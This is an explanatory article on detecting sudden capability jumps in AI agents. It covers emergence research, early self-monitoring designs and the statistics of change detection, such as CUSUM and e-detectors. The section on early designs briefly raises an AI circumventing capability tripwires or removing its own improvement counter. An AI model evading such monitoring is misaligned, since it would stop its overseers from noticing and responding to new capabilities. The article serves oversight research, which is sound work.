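# Can an AI system reliably notice when its own capabilities have jumped?

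## What does it mean for an AI system to notice a jump in its own capabilities?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work through a task in many steps, such as running programs, searching files and checking the results. Suppose an agent solves about 60% of its tasks for several months, then rises to 80% within a few days. The agent may have become more capable, but it may also have been given easier tasks, been graded more leniently, or had a lucky week. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, originally to catch manufacturing faults, and they call the field quickest detection. The aim is to detect a change soon after it happens while raising few false alarms.

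The question matters because a safety test measures a system's abilities only on the day of the test. People use the results to decide what the system may do unsupervised and how closely to check its work, but its abilities may have changed since then.

### Capability, jumps, acceleration and drift

Capability here means what a system can do with given resources when it tries, while performance is what it happens to show. An experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), illustrates the difference. They reset the final layers of a small language model and retrained it 80 times, from different random starting points, on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the 80 copies fell into two groups. One group scored at least 25%, the score expected from blind guessing,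 and the other scored near 0% because those copies had not learned to answer in the required format. A rise from 0% to 25% on this exam is therefore a large gain in performance that need not involve any new knowledge of the exam's subjects.

A capability jump is a rise in capability that happens over a short time and is large compared with normal variation, such as a large gain in one week after which capability stays level. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate at which capability grows. A system that used to gain one point a month and now gains three has accelerated, even if no single month looks unusual. Drift is a gradual change with no single moment at which it happens. A jump and acceleration can happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that, on three of them, reasoning models, which write out intermediate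 steps before answering, brought both a one-off rise and a trend roughly two to three times as steep.

A jump can come from new weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. It can also happen without any change to the weights if the operator allows more computation per answer, so that the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts, or connects a new tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent that keeps notes may accumulate enough of them to stop repeating its old mistakes. Some systems keep learning during deployment, so their weights change while they are in use. These causes often overlap. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up computation per answer, trained more heavily by reinforcement (rewarding successful attempts) and introduced reasoning text over the same few months, which makes it hard even afterwards to tell which of them caused the improvement.

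Capability depends on resources, so we have to specify what counts as the system. Giving an unchanged model ten times as long to think lets the deployed agent do more, even though the model could always have done as much with that time. Any safeguard has to deal with what the deployed agent can do.

### Whether a rise looks sudden depends on the scale

The agent's move from 60% to 80% is bigger than a move from 90% to 97% in percentage points, but smaller in log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures), where the steps are 0.98 and 1.28. Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every six months, growth measured in minutes keeps getting faster, while the logarithm of the length rises at a constant rate.

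The apparent size of a jump also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose each task takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. If an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80%, its reliability per step rises from 97.5% to 98.9%. That is a gain of 1.4 percentage points, but it also means the agent makes fewer than half as many errors per step.

This kind of arithmetic was behind a long dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the researcher's choice of metric produces the effect. An exact-match score gives no credit unless every token (a word or piece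 of a word) is right. For a 20-token answer, per-token accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% give exact-match scores of about 1%, 12%, 36% and 82% if errors are independent, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergence this way, with sharp curves for accuracy and smooth ones for the probability a model gives to the right token.

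Part of the confusion came from the word "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that researchers also use the word for any ability that nobody explicitly trained, even if it appeared gradually.

Later experiments support a position between the two camps. Most earlier studies trained one model per size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models from different random starting points on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those that could do the task and those that could not. The share that could do it rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size can therefore see a leap just because one model failed and the next size up succeeded. To check whether all-or-nothing marking had created the split, Zhao and colleagues rescored the answers by the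 model's worst error on any one token, a continuous measure, and the two clusters remained.

All of this compares different models, whereas a detector has to follow one system over time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It examines ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated series of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a point that varied from run to run. The rise coincided with the model learning particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Transplanting the patterns of 16 attention heads from the copy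 just after the rise into the copy just before it recovered most of the difference. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot explain these jumps.

It is less certain how common such behaviour is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Many of the other 28 were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models improved in general, so not all of them were sudden breakthroughs. The pattern could also depend on the laboratory, as results on one set of common-sense questions went up and down in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity, but not all of it.

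Some reported jumps result from how the tests are scored, while others are real changes inside a single model that happen at times nobody can predict from its size. The direct demonstrations of real jumps come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. They still give a reason not to rely on one overall average, since a sudden gain in a single skill may barely change it.

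### Three observers

"The system notices" can mean that the model, a monitor in the agent's software, or the developer notices, and each uses different evidence.

The model has its instructions, its task, and any notes and tool descriptions the software supplies. It has no record of last month's success rate unless someone provides one. A model with new weights also has no memory of being the old one, so without such a record it may have nothing to compare its current abilities with.

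A monitor has a record of the system's past interactions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that followed from a user or a tool. The monitor scores each interaction and tracks the sequence of scores to answer Xie's question, "Has the system's behavior changed?" A change could come from the model, its search system, its tools, the feedback it gets or the requests people send, and the scores alone don't show which. Because a monitor may also have no access to the model's internal workings, Xie would base the statistics on the visible record and treat internal data as optional.

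The developer can keep the old weights and run the old and new versions on the same tasks. It can also examine the model's internals, as Baherwani and colleagues did with neighbouring copies. But it often can't see the tools and memory that customers have built around the model.

If a provider replaces the weights behind an unchanged product name, the developer knows the exact hour of the change, but the customer's monitor shows only a shift in scores. An agent at a customer's site can also become more capable by building up a library of solved problems over three months, and the customer's monitor may record that whole process without the developer seeing any of it.

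### Early designs for self-monitoring

The idea that a self-improving program should track its own progress and pause is at least 25 years old. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a program that rewrites itself far surpasses human ability in a very short time. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the program slows down and asks its programmers for directions. His example was a primitive program like Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early self-improving system, which ran without this safeguard.

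The trigger was an "improvements counter". It goes up by one each time the program creates or improves a rule of thumb, tunes a parameter successfully or makes a discovery. In the simple version, a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day sets off the alarm if it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. The software checks the count after every improvement because a fast machine could improve a lot in an hour. A more general version counts improvements since a programmer last approved the program's progress. At 50,000 the program stops trying to improve itself, and if the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

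The 24-hour rule is very insensitive because the pace of improvement has to rise fiftyfold to trigger it. A program that tripled its pace and stayed there would never do so. The approval rule is stricter when nobody is around. During a two-week holiday, about 3,600 improvements a day would trigger it. Yudkowsky conceded that counting improvements misses gains that appear only in their quality. He also expected nearly every alert to be a false alarm about a takeoff, but thought programmers should be present for an ordinary steep climb too.

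A counter of this kind works only while the program is too simple to notice and remove it. Beyond that point, Yudkowsky argued, the system must have its own reason to pause. It would compare its growth with the guidance it had received from people, and would treat further growth as undesirable once its growth had outpaced that guidance. Such a system might even report improvements that the counter had missed. The scheme relies heavily on the system's estimates of itself, and Yudkowsky maintained that an AI would not share the human bias towards overestimating oneself. He was reasoning about minds designed by programmers, however, and the claim needs evidence for language models, which learn from human writing.

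In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the developer monitors the system for new capabilities. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes an "ability tripwire" as regular testing, with a shutdown if new abilities appear, if the system seems to be improving quickly at some skill, or if it comes close to a set threshold. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, the system doesn't know it is being tested, so the tests don't depend on its honesty about its abilities. Bostrom warned that an advanced AI might find a way around the tripwire, and that developers might lose patience with repeated shutdowns and undermine it themselves.

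AI companies later adopted the tripwire idea in their safety policies. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would call for strong, possibly costly protections if they appeared. These tripwires are triggered by the level of capability a model has reached. Bostrom's version, like Yudkowsky's counter, could also be triggered by how fast capabilities are growing.

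### Why "reliably" needs two numbers

Developers lose patience with a detector that often raises false alarms, but they can reduce these only by making it slower to react. If the agent attempts 20 independent tasks a day at its old success rate of 60%, it solves 12 on average, but by luck it will solve 16 or more on about one day in twenty. A monitor that raises an alarm on any such day will therefore give a false alarm about every 20 days. If the success rate rises to 80%, the alarm comes after 1.6 days on average. Requiring two days in a row with 16 or more tasks solved cuts false alarms to about one every 400 days, but lengthens the average wait after a real rise to about four days.

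The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time, or number of observations, from a change to the alarm. Judging a monitor requires both figures, because making it more sensitive shortens the delay but also produces more false alarms. The acceptable balance depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a new round of tests, a false alarm wastes some computing time, and the operator can use the quick rule. If it halts the agent, the operator will want the slower rule, and has to decide whether four days is too long to leave a more capable agent under the old safeguards.

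## How quickly can any detector notice a change without too many false alarms?

The two-day rule for the agent was only a guess at a good rule. Researchers in quickest detection look for the rule with the shortest delay for a given interval between false alarms, and try to prove how short that delay can be.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard problem. Observations arrive one at a time and follow a probability law P₀ until some unknown moment, after which they follow a different law, P₁. After each observation, the monitor must either raise an alarm or wait for the next one, using only the observations so far. Statisticians call a procedure for making this decision a stopping rule. The simplest theory assumes that the monitor knows both laws and that the observations are independent.

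In the agent's case, each observation is a pass or a failure. A pass has probability 0.60 under P₀ and 0.80 under P₁, so it is 1.33 times as probable after the change as before. A failure is half as probable. The log-likelihood ratios, the natural logarithms of these two numbers, are 0.288 for a pass and −0.693 for a failure.

After the change, the average log-likelihood ratio is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.0915 nats per task (a nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms). This average is the KL divergence D(P₁‖P₀), or D. Before the change, the average is −0.105. A running total of the ratios therefore tends to fall while the agent's success rate is 60% and rise once it is 80%.

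### If the operator knows how often jumps happen

Suppose jumps occur about once per 50,000 tasks, so each task has a chance ρ = 1/50,000 of being the first after a jump. In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev found the best way to use this information. After each task, his rule updates the probability that a jump has already happened, and it raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold such as 95%.

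Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the formula for updating this probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the change has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't:

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the latest result

The odds that a change has happened start at zero. Adding ρ allows for the chance that the change came just before the latest task. A pass on that task then multiplies the odds by 1.33, and a failure multiplies them by 0.5. An alarm at 95% needs odds of 19 to 1. If the chance of a change is the same at every task, no rule with the same probability of a premature alarm has a shorter average delay.

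ρ is hard to set because nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI agents jump in ability, and some causes, such as the release of a new model, follow a company's schedule instead of occurring with a constant probability. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, find the approach useful in certain applications, but think it is mainly interesting because it leads to good detection rules for cases where no such figure is available.

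### CUSUM and the worst case

The statistician E. S. Page had already proposed a rule of that kind in 1954. His detector, CUSUM, adds up the log-likelihood ratios but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log-likelihood ratio of the latest result)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall by about 105 over 1,000 ordinary tasks. After a jump, it would take more than 1,100 tasks to return to its starting point.

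Starting from zero, the sum would reach the alarm threshold of 9.21 after 33 passes in a row. A real agent also fails some tasks, and each failure cancels about 2.4 passes. Over a long stretch, the sum still rises at an 80% pass rate, but at 60% it keeps returning to zero.

The delay in detecting a change depends partly on luck and timing, so a fair comparison of rules needs a standard measure of delay. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed using the average delay for the worst moment of change and the worst results before it. Moshe Pollak's 1985 measure also uses the worst moment, but averages over the earlier results that had not caused an alarm. For CUSUM, the worst case under either measure is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure,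 so no rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay.

### The limit on speed

When the false-alarm interval γ is very long, the shortest possible delay is about

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

To see why, suppose a detector usually raises the alarm within d tasks of a change. After a change, the evidence grows by D nats per task, so the results that trigger the alarm are about e^(dD) times less likely to occur by luck while the agent's success rate is still 60%. Each stretch of d ordinary tasks therefore has at least about an e^(−dD) chance of causing a false alarm, so false alarms come at least once every d × e^(dD) tasks or so. If the operator wants an interval of γ tasks between false alarms, dD has to be at least about ln γ − ln d. As γ grows, ln d becomes small compared with ln γ, which leaves the formula above.

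For the rise from 60% to 80%, the formula gives about 101 tasks when γ is 10,000 and about 151 when γ is 1,000,000, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer takes only about 50 more tasks. The size of the rise matters far more, because D is roughly proportional to its square. For a rise from 60% to 65%, D is only 0.0053 nats, and the formula gives about 1,740 tasks when γ is 10,000.

These figures are higher than the best achievable delays because ln d isn't negligible at such intervals. In *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation*, Lee and Xie (2026) simulated a problem with D = 0.08 and γ = 1,000. The formula gives 86 observations, but a CUSUM given the pre-change and post-change distributions needed only 43.9 on average.

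A better approximation treats CUSUM's sum as a continuous random motion with a steady drift. The delay is then about (x − 1 + e^(−x)) / D, where x is the positive number that satisfies e^x − x − 1 = γD. This gives 43 for Lee and Xie's problem, close to the simulated value. The last column below shows the results for the agent.

| Success rate after the change | False-alarm interval γ (tasks) | ln γ / D (tasks) | Delay of a CUSUM tuned to exactly γ (tasks) |
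|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 101 | 64 |
| 80% | 1,000,000 | 151 | 114 |
| 65% | 10,000 | 1,740 | 580 |
| 65% | 1,000,000 | 2,610 | 1,430 |

The ln γ / D column is about right for a CUSUM whose threshold is ln γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that this threshold guarantees an interval of at least γ between false alarms, but the actual interval can be much longer. With a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21, the agent's monitor would go more than 100,000 tasks between false alarms. An operator who can simulate the baseline can lower the threshold until the interval is exactly 10,000 tasks, which shortens the detection delay to about 64 tasks.

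Because CUSUM is optimal, 64 tasks is close to the minimum for any detector that uses only pass/fail results. At 20 tasks a day, that takes a little over three days, compared with about four for the two-day rule. A monitor that pools 1,000 tasks a day from many copies of the agent could detect the change in about an hour and a half, provided all the copies had changed.

### How many alarms are real

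A false-alarm interval (γ) of 10,000 tasks may be short compared with the time between real jumps. A monitor in regular use must restart after every alarm, and Xie and colleagues note that false alarms then come at a rate of 1/γ. Suppose that real jumps come once per 50,000 tasks and the monitor catches all of them. In a million tasks there will be 20 real jumps and, with γ = 10,000, about 100 false alarms, so only about 17% of alarms are real. Raising γ to 1,000,000 leaves about one false alarm, so about 95% of alarms are real.

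Shiryaev's rule gives the same figures. A threshold of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds from a starting chance of 1 in 50,000 takes a total likelihood ratio of about 950,000. A threshold of one in six means odds of 1 to 5, which takes a total likelihood ratio of only 10,000. For a given rate of jumps, choosing γ is therefore much like choosing how sure to be before raising an alarm.

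An operator who gets five false alarms for every real one may soon lose patience. That is a reason to accept the extra 50 tasks of delay, unless the system could do serious harm during those tasks.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Veeravalli and Banerjee show that Shiryaev's rule also minimises the average delay plus λ times the probability of a false alarm. Here λ is the number of tasks of delay that the operator considers as bad as one false alarm. If the operator would let a more capable agent do 50 extra tasks under outdated safeguards to avoid one false alarm, λ is 50.

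The same idea gives a simple rule for a monitor that runs for years. False alarms cost λ/γ per task. Delays cost the rate of real jumps multiplied by the average delay, which grows like ln γ / D. The total is lowest when

γ = λD / (rate of real jumps)

With one jump per 50,000 tasks and D = 0.0915, the best γ is about 4,600 times λ. An interval of 10,000 tasks is therefore right if a false alarm is about as bad as two tasks of delay, for instance because it only starts an automatic test that uses few resources, and an interval of 1,000,000 is right if it is about as bad as 220 tasks of delay. When jumps are rarer, the operator should lengthen γ in proportion, so that the same share of alarms are real.

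This calculation assumes that each additional task of delay is equally harmful. That assumption fails if a more capable agent could do something irreversible in a single task. No choice of threshold solves that problem, because a detector that uses only passes and failures can't distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one within a few tasks without constant false alarms. The operator would then need safeguards that work before the alarm goes off.

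### Watching many skills

A sudden gain in one skill may barely move an overall average, so a monitor may have to track many skills separately. Suppose it gives the agent one task for each of 100 skills in every round of testing and runs a CUSUM on each skill. If each CUSUM has a false-alarm interval of 10,000 rounds, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every 100 rounds. To bring the overall interval back to 10,000 rounds, each CUSUM needs an interval of 1,000,000. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in one skill then takes about 114 rounds instead of about 64.

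Watching K skills adds about ln K nats to the evidence that each one needs. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) implies that this correction works even if the skills are correlated, because it shows that the average of several valid detectors of a certain type is itself a valid detector. If the average of 100 detectors has to reach γ and only one skill's detector rises, that detector has to reach about 100γ, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

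Collecting the data takes more work, since 114 rounds of 100 tasks make 11,400 tasks. A monitor can react much sooner if many skills improve together and it combines the evidence from all of them. If all 100 skills rose from 60% to 80% at once and their results were independent, one or two rounds would be enough.

### If the size of the jump is unknown

The CUSUM for the agent is designed for a rise to exactly 80%, but nobody knows in advance how large a jump will be. It works only if the new success rate is above about 71%. Below that, failures subtract more on average than passes add, so the sum still tends to fall. It could miss a lasting rise to 65% for a very long time. A CUSUM designed for 65% would also detect a rise to 80%, but with a threshold of 9.21 it would take about 247 tasks, compared with 101 for the one designed for 80%.

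One solution is the generalised likelihood ratio. After each task, the detector tries every possible moment of change and every possible new success rate, and uses the combination that best fits the results. This works for jumps of any size. But searching over many explanations makes it easier to fit noise, so the threshold has to be higher for the same false-alarm interval. The detector also has to revisit old results after each task, because in general it can't reduce them to a single running sum as CUSUM does. Engineers often limit the search to a recent window.

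The window-limited CUSUM that Lee and Xie study needs less computation. It estimates the new distribution from the last w observations, say 32, and uses that estimate to calculate the log-likelihood ratio of the next observation, which enters the window only afterwards. If the detector scored an observation with an estimate that already included it, random fluctuations would look like evidence of a change. Scoring each observation first avoids this, so a threshold of ln γ still guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least γ, however poor the estimates are.

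Poor estimates of the new distribution lengthen the detection delay. Lee and Xie prove that the evidence per observation falls by exactly the average KL divergence between the true new distribution and the estimated one. In their simulations with one unknown parameter and γ = 1,000, the delay for a clear change (D = 0.08) was 49.3 observations, against 43.9 for a CUSUM that knew the new distribution. For a weak change (D = 0.02), it was 155.3 against 114.3. With two unknown parameters and the same weak change, it was 205.1 against 113.2.

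In that last case a mixture method was slightly faster, at 192.3. A mixture averages the evidence over several candidate laws chosen in advance instead of estimating one new law. For the agent, an operator might average over rises to 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. Averaging over five candidates raises the evidence needed from the best one by at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats, which is about 18 tasks if the true rate is 80%.

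### If the baseline is unknown

The 60% figure is also an estimate. If it comes from 200 tasks, its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the estimate is 56.5% when the true rate is 60%, a detector that looks for a rise of any size will treat the agent's ordinary performance as an improvement. The evidence for this nonexistent change grows by about 0.0025 nats per task, so even a detector with a nominal false-alarm interval of 1,000,000 tasks will raise a false alarm after roughly 5,500.

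Recent work deals with the problem by treating detection as gambling. Start with a known baseline of 60%. A gambler has a wealth of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that are fair if the success rate is 60%. In the version for scores between 0 and 1 given by Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by

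1 + λ × (score − baseline)

Here λ is the size of the bet, not the penalty for a false alarm. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. With λ = 0.833, a pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.33 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5, the same likelihood ratios as before. While the success rate is 60%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the rate rises to 80%, the wealth typically doubles about every eight tasks. Very large wealth is therefore evidence that the success rate is no longer at its 60% baseline.

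Since nobody knows when the change will come, a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins before every task. The detector adds up all the gamblers' wealth and raises an alarm when the total reaches γ. Shin and colleagues call this kind of total an e-detector. If nothing has changed, the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected amount the gamblers brought in, which is 1 per task. Since the total at the alarm is at least γ, a false alarm takes at least γ tasks on average. A detector that follows only the richest gambler is a form of CUSUM. At the same threshold, it never raises an alarm earlier than a detector that uses the total, but an operator who knows the baseline well can often lower its threshold.

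They also derive an upper limit on the delay when the gamblers use the right bet. For the rise from 60% to 80% with γ = 10,000, the limit is about 120 tasks. It holds at ordinary false-alarm intervals, whereas ln γ / D is an approximation that applies only to very long ones.

A mean false-alarm interval can hide many early alarms. For example, a rule that raised a false alarm immediately half the time and after 20,000 tasks otherwise would have a mean interval of about 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations to be at most n/γ. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 tasks is at most 1%. E-detectors of this kind satisfy the condition, so the total also limits early false alarms.

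If the baseline is uncertain, the simplest adjustment is to use a range. The operator could set the odds so that the gamblers can't expect to profit at any success rate up to 65%. The operator then doesn't need to know the exact rate, which may even vary as long as it stays below 65%. But detection takes longer. For a rise to 80%, ln γ / D goes from 101 tasks to about 170 at γ = 10,000. The monitor also can't be relied on to notice rises that stay below 65%.

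Shin and colleagues demonstrated this approach on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in each game from 2010 to 2018. Their baseline was an average margin of −1 or worse, and they looked for an average above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

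When the operator can't even give a range, Saha and Ramdas use a separate group of gamblers for every possible baseline, each betting at odds that are fair for that baseline. The detector raises an alarm only when every group's total has reached γ. If the success rate has never changed, one of the candidate baselines is correct. The group for that baseline is betting at fair odds, so its total rarely reaches γ.

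Now suppose the rate was 60% for a long time and then rose to 80%. The gamblers betting against a baseline of 60% profit from the new results, while those betting against 80% have already profited from the old ones. Eventually no single baseline fits all the results, and even the smallest total reaches γ.

This works only if the record from before the change is long enough. If the agent jumped to 80% before its first task, the data would look the same as if it had always been at 80%. Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay is again about ln γ / D, the usual value, when the record from before the change is long compared with ln γ.

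The formula for comparing two averages gives a rough estimate of how many new tasks the monitor needs. Comparing T old tasks with d new ones is about as informative as comparing Td / (T + d) new tasks with a known baseline. To get as much information as 101 new tasks would give with a known baseline, the monitor needs about 112 new tasks if it has 1,000 old ones, and about 204 if it has 200. If it has only 100 old tasks, no number of new ones is enough, because Td / (T + d) is always less than T.

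Other researchers keep an estimated baseline but restrict the bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) warns that bettors can profit from errors in the estimate even when nothing has changed, and builds on a method that penalises bets to prevent this. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the betting approach, describes another detector, by Shekhar and Ramdas, that calculates one range of plausible averages from the first observation forwards and others from the latest observation backwards. It raises an alarm when the ranges no longer overlap.

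### If the results are correlated

An agent's results are rarely independent. It may retry the same task several times, or receive a batch of similar requests from one customer. Suppose that tasks come in batches of ten and that the agent always passes or fails a whole batch together. A CUSUM that treats the ten results as independent adds 2.88 to its total for a successful batch, so with a threshold of 9.21 it raises an alarm during the fourth successful batch in a row. At a success rate of 60%, it raises a false alarm about every 150 tasks, although the operator expected at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms.

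Xie and colleagues describe a general CUSUM that solves this problem by comparing how probable each result was under the two laws, given all the earlier ones. In the example, the first result of a batch reveals the other nine, so those nine are equally certain under both laws and add nothing to the sum. Tze Leung Lai showed that, under certain conditions, the limit on detection speed has the same form, with D replaced by the long-run average evidence per observation after the change.

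Betting detectors can also handle correlated results, because their guarantee only requires the odds before each task to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The operator still has to know, or at least limit, how much the earlier results reveal about the next one.

Correlation also slows detection. A batch of ten identical results carries only as much evidence as a single task. With one false alarm per 10,000 batches, the minimum delay in detecting the rise from 60% to 80% is still about 64 observations. Each observation is now a batch of ten, so the minimum delay is about 640 tasks.

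## Which measurements of itself should the system track?

An operator who wants an earlier alarm usually gains more by collecting more evidence from each observation than by accepting more false alarms. The minimum delay is ln γ / D, so it is inversely proportional to D, the evidence per observation, but varies only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms. Xie argues that no single score suits every system. The main candidates are success on anchor tasks, success adjusted for difficulty, time or tokens used, prediction loss, and signals inside the network.

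### Success on anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are a fixed set of tasks that the system attempts repeatedly, so its score doesn't depend on what customers happen to ask for. The main drawback is having to run them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. One of the agent's main tests has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper uses 574 past runs from 52 days to examine how many questions the developers could leave out.

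Their preferred method sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into equal groups and takes one question from each. The estimated score differed from the full score by an average of 2.65 percentage points with 100 questions, 1.40 with 200 and 0.99 with 300. A rise from 60% to 80% would be noticeable even with 100 questions, but a two-point rise could easily be missed. She and Lin did not measure how often a shorter test would miss a real change or cause a false alarm.

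Another method tested was to skip questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed and reuse the old results. When this left only a fifth of the questions to run, the average error was 7.36 points. A worse flaw for detecting jumps is that a more capable agent may start to solve questions it always used to fail, and the monitor would still count them as failures.

Repeated runs of the same system also differ. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's word choice. Total scores are steadier, because many tasks have nearly certain outcomes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gave a small coding agent 128 tasks in two separate sessions, with four attempts per task in each session. The agent never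 solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 varied. The standard deviation of a session's score was about 1.0 percentage point, whereas it would have been 1.75 points if all 512 attempts in a session had had the same chance of success.

The noise also depends on the model. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its full web-development test three times on each of several Anthropic models, and the standard deviation of the grade ranged from 0.004 to about 0.025 across models. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a sixfold difference is a good reason to measure each system's noise separately.

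Anchor tasks miss any jump in a skill they don't test. They can also miss gains from memory or tools if the developer runs them on a clean copy of the model. If the developer runs them on the deployed agent instead, an agent that keeps notes may record the answers. The developer can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and its notes, then deleting the copy.

### Difficulty determines the speed of detection

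Some anchor tasks provide far more evidence than others. To compare them, suppose the agent's ability rises by one logit (a unit of log-odds), which multiplies its odds of success on every task by about 2.72. The table shows how much evidence each task would then give and the resulting delay bound for a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | D (nats per task) | ln γ / D (tasks) |
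|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.0097 | 950 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.043 | 216 |
| 34% | 58% | 0.123 | 75 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.111 | 83 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 0.013 | 702 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.0026 | 3,490 |

The same gain in ability takes more than eight times as long to detect on tasks the agent passes 95% of the time as on tasks it passes half the time. A one-logit gain is easiest to detect on tasks the agent now passes about a third of the time.

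A test is saturated when the system already passes nearly everything, which leaves little room for the score to rise. On 100 tasks with a 95% success rate, improving to a perfect score would add only five points, and the standard deviation from chance alone is 2.2 points. At a 50% success rate, the score could rise by 50 points, and the standard deviation is 5. If the last few failures come from questions with wrong answer keys, no improvement in ability will raise the score.

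Hard tasks are much better than easy ones for detecting a jump because an unexpected success is strong evidence of one. On tasks with a 5% success rate, each pass adds 0.92 nats to the CUSUM and each failure subtracts 0.08. Eleven passes in a row would take the sum from zero to the threshold of 9.21. On tasks with a 95% success rate, each pass adds 0.03 nats and each failure subtracts 0.97, so the agent would need 287 passes in a row, and each failure would cancel about 30 passes.

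Many existing tests contain a lot of items that provide little information about a given model because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found many such items among the 5,255 in eight safety benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the problem is worst for the weakest and strongest models, and that treating the estimated difficulties as exact makes the problem look worse than it is.

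An operator should therefore include some tasks that are currently much too hard. We learn little about the small coding agent now from the 83 tasks it never solved, but those tasks could become the most useful ones after a jump. But they shouldn't be treated as impossible. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of failing it eight times in a row. If the monitor's baseline success rate for that task were zero, the first lucky pass would count as infinite evidence of a jump.

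### Success adjusted for difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a one-unit rise in θ is the one-logit gain in the table. Once the developer has estimated a and b, the system can answer different questions each time and still get comparable scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains how adaptive tests use this to choose questions. After each answer, they update the ability estimate, then pick the question that would improve it most. In the simplest model, that is the question with a predicted success rate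 closest to 50%.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this on copies of six language models saved during training. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of 102 other models. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, stayed roughly level over the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept rising. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed this improvement.

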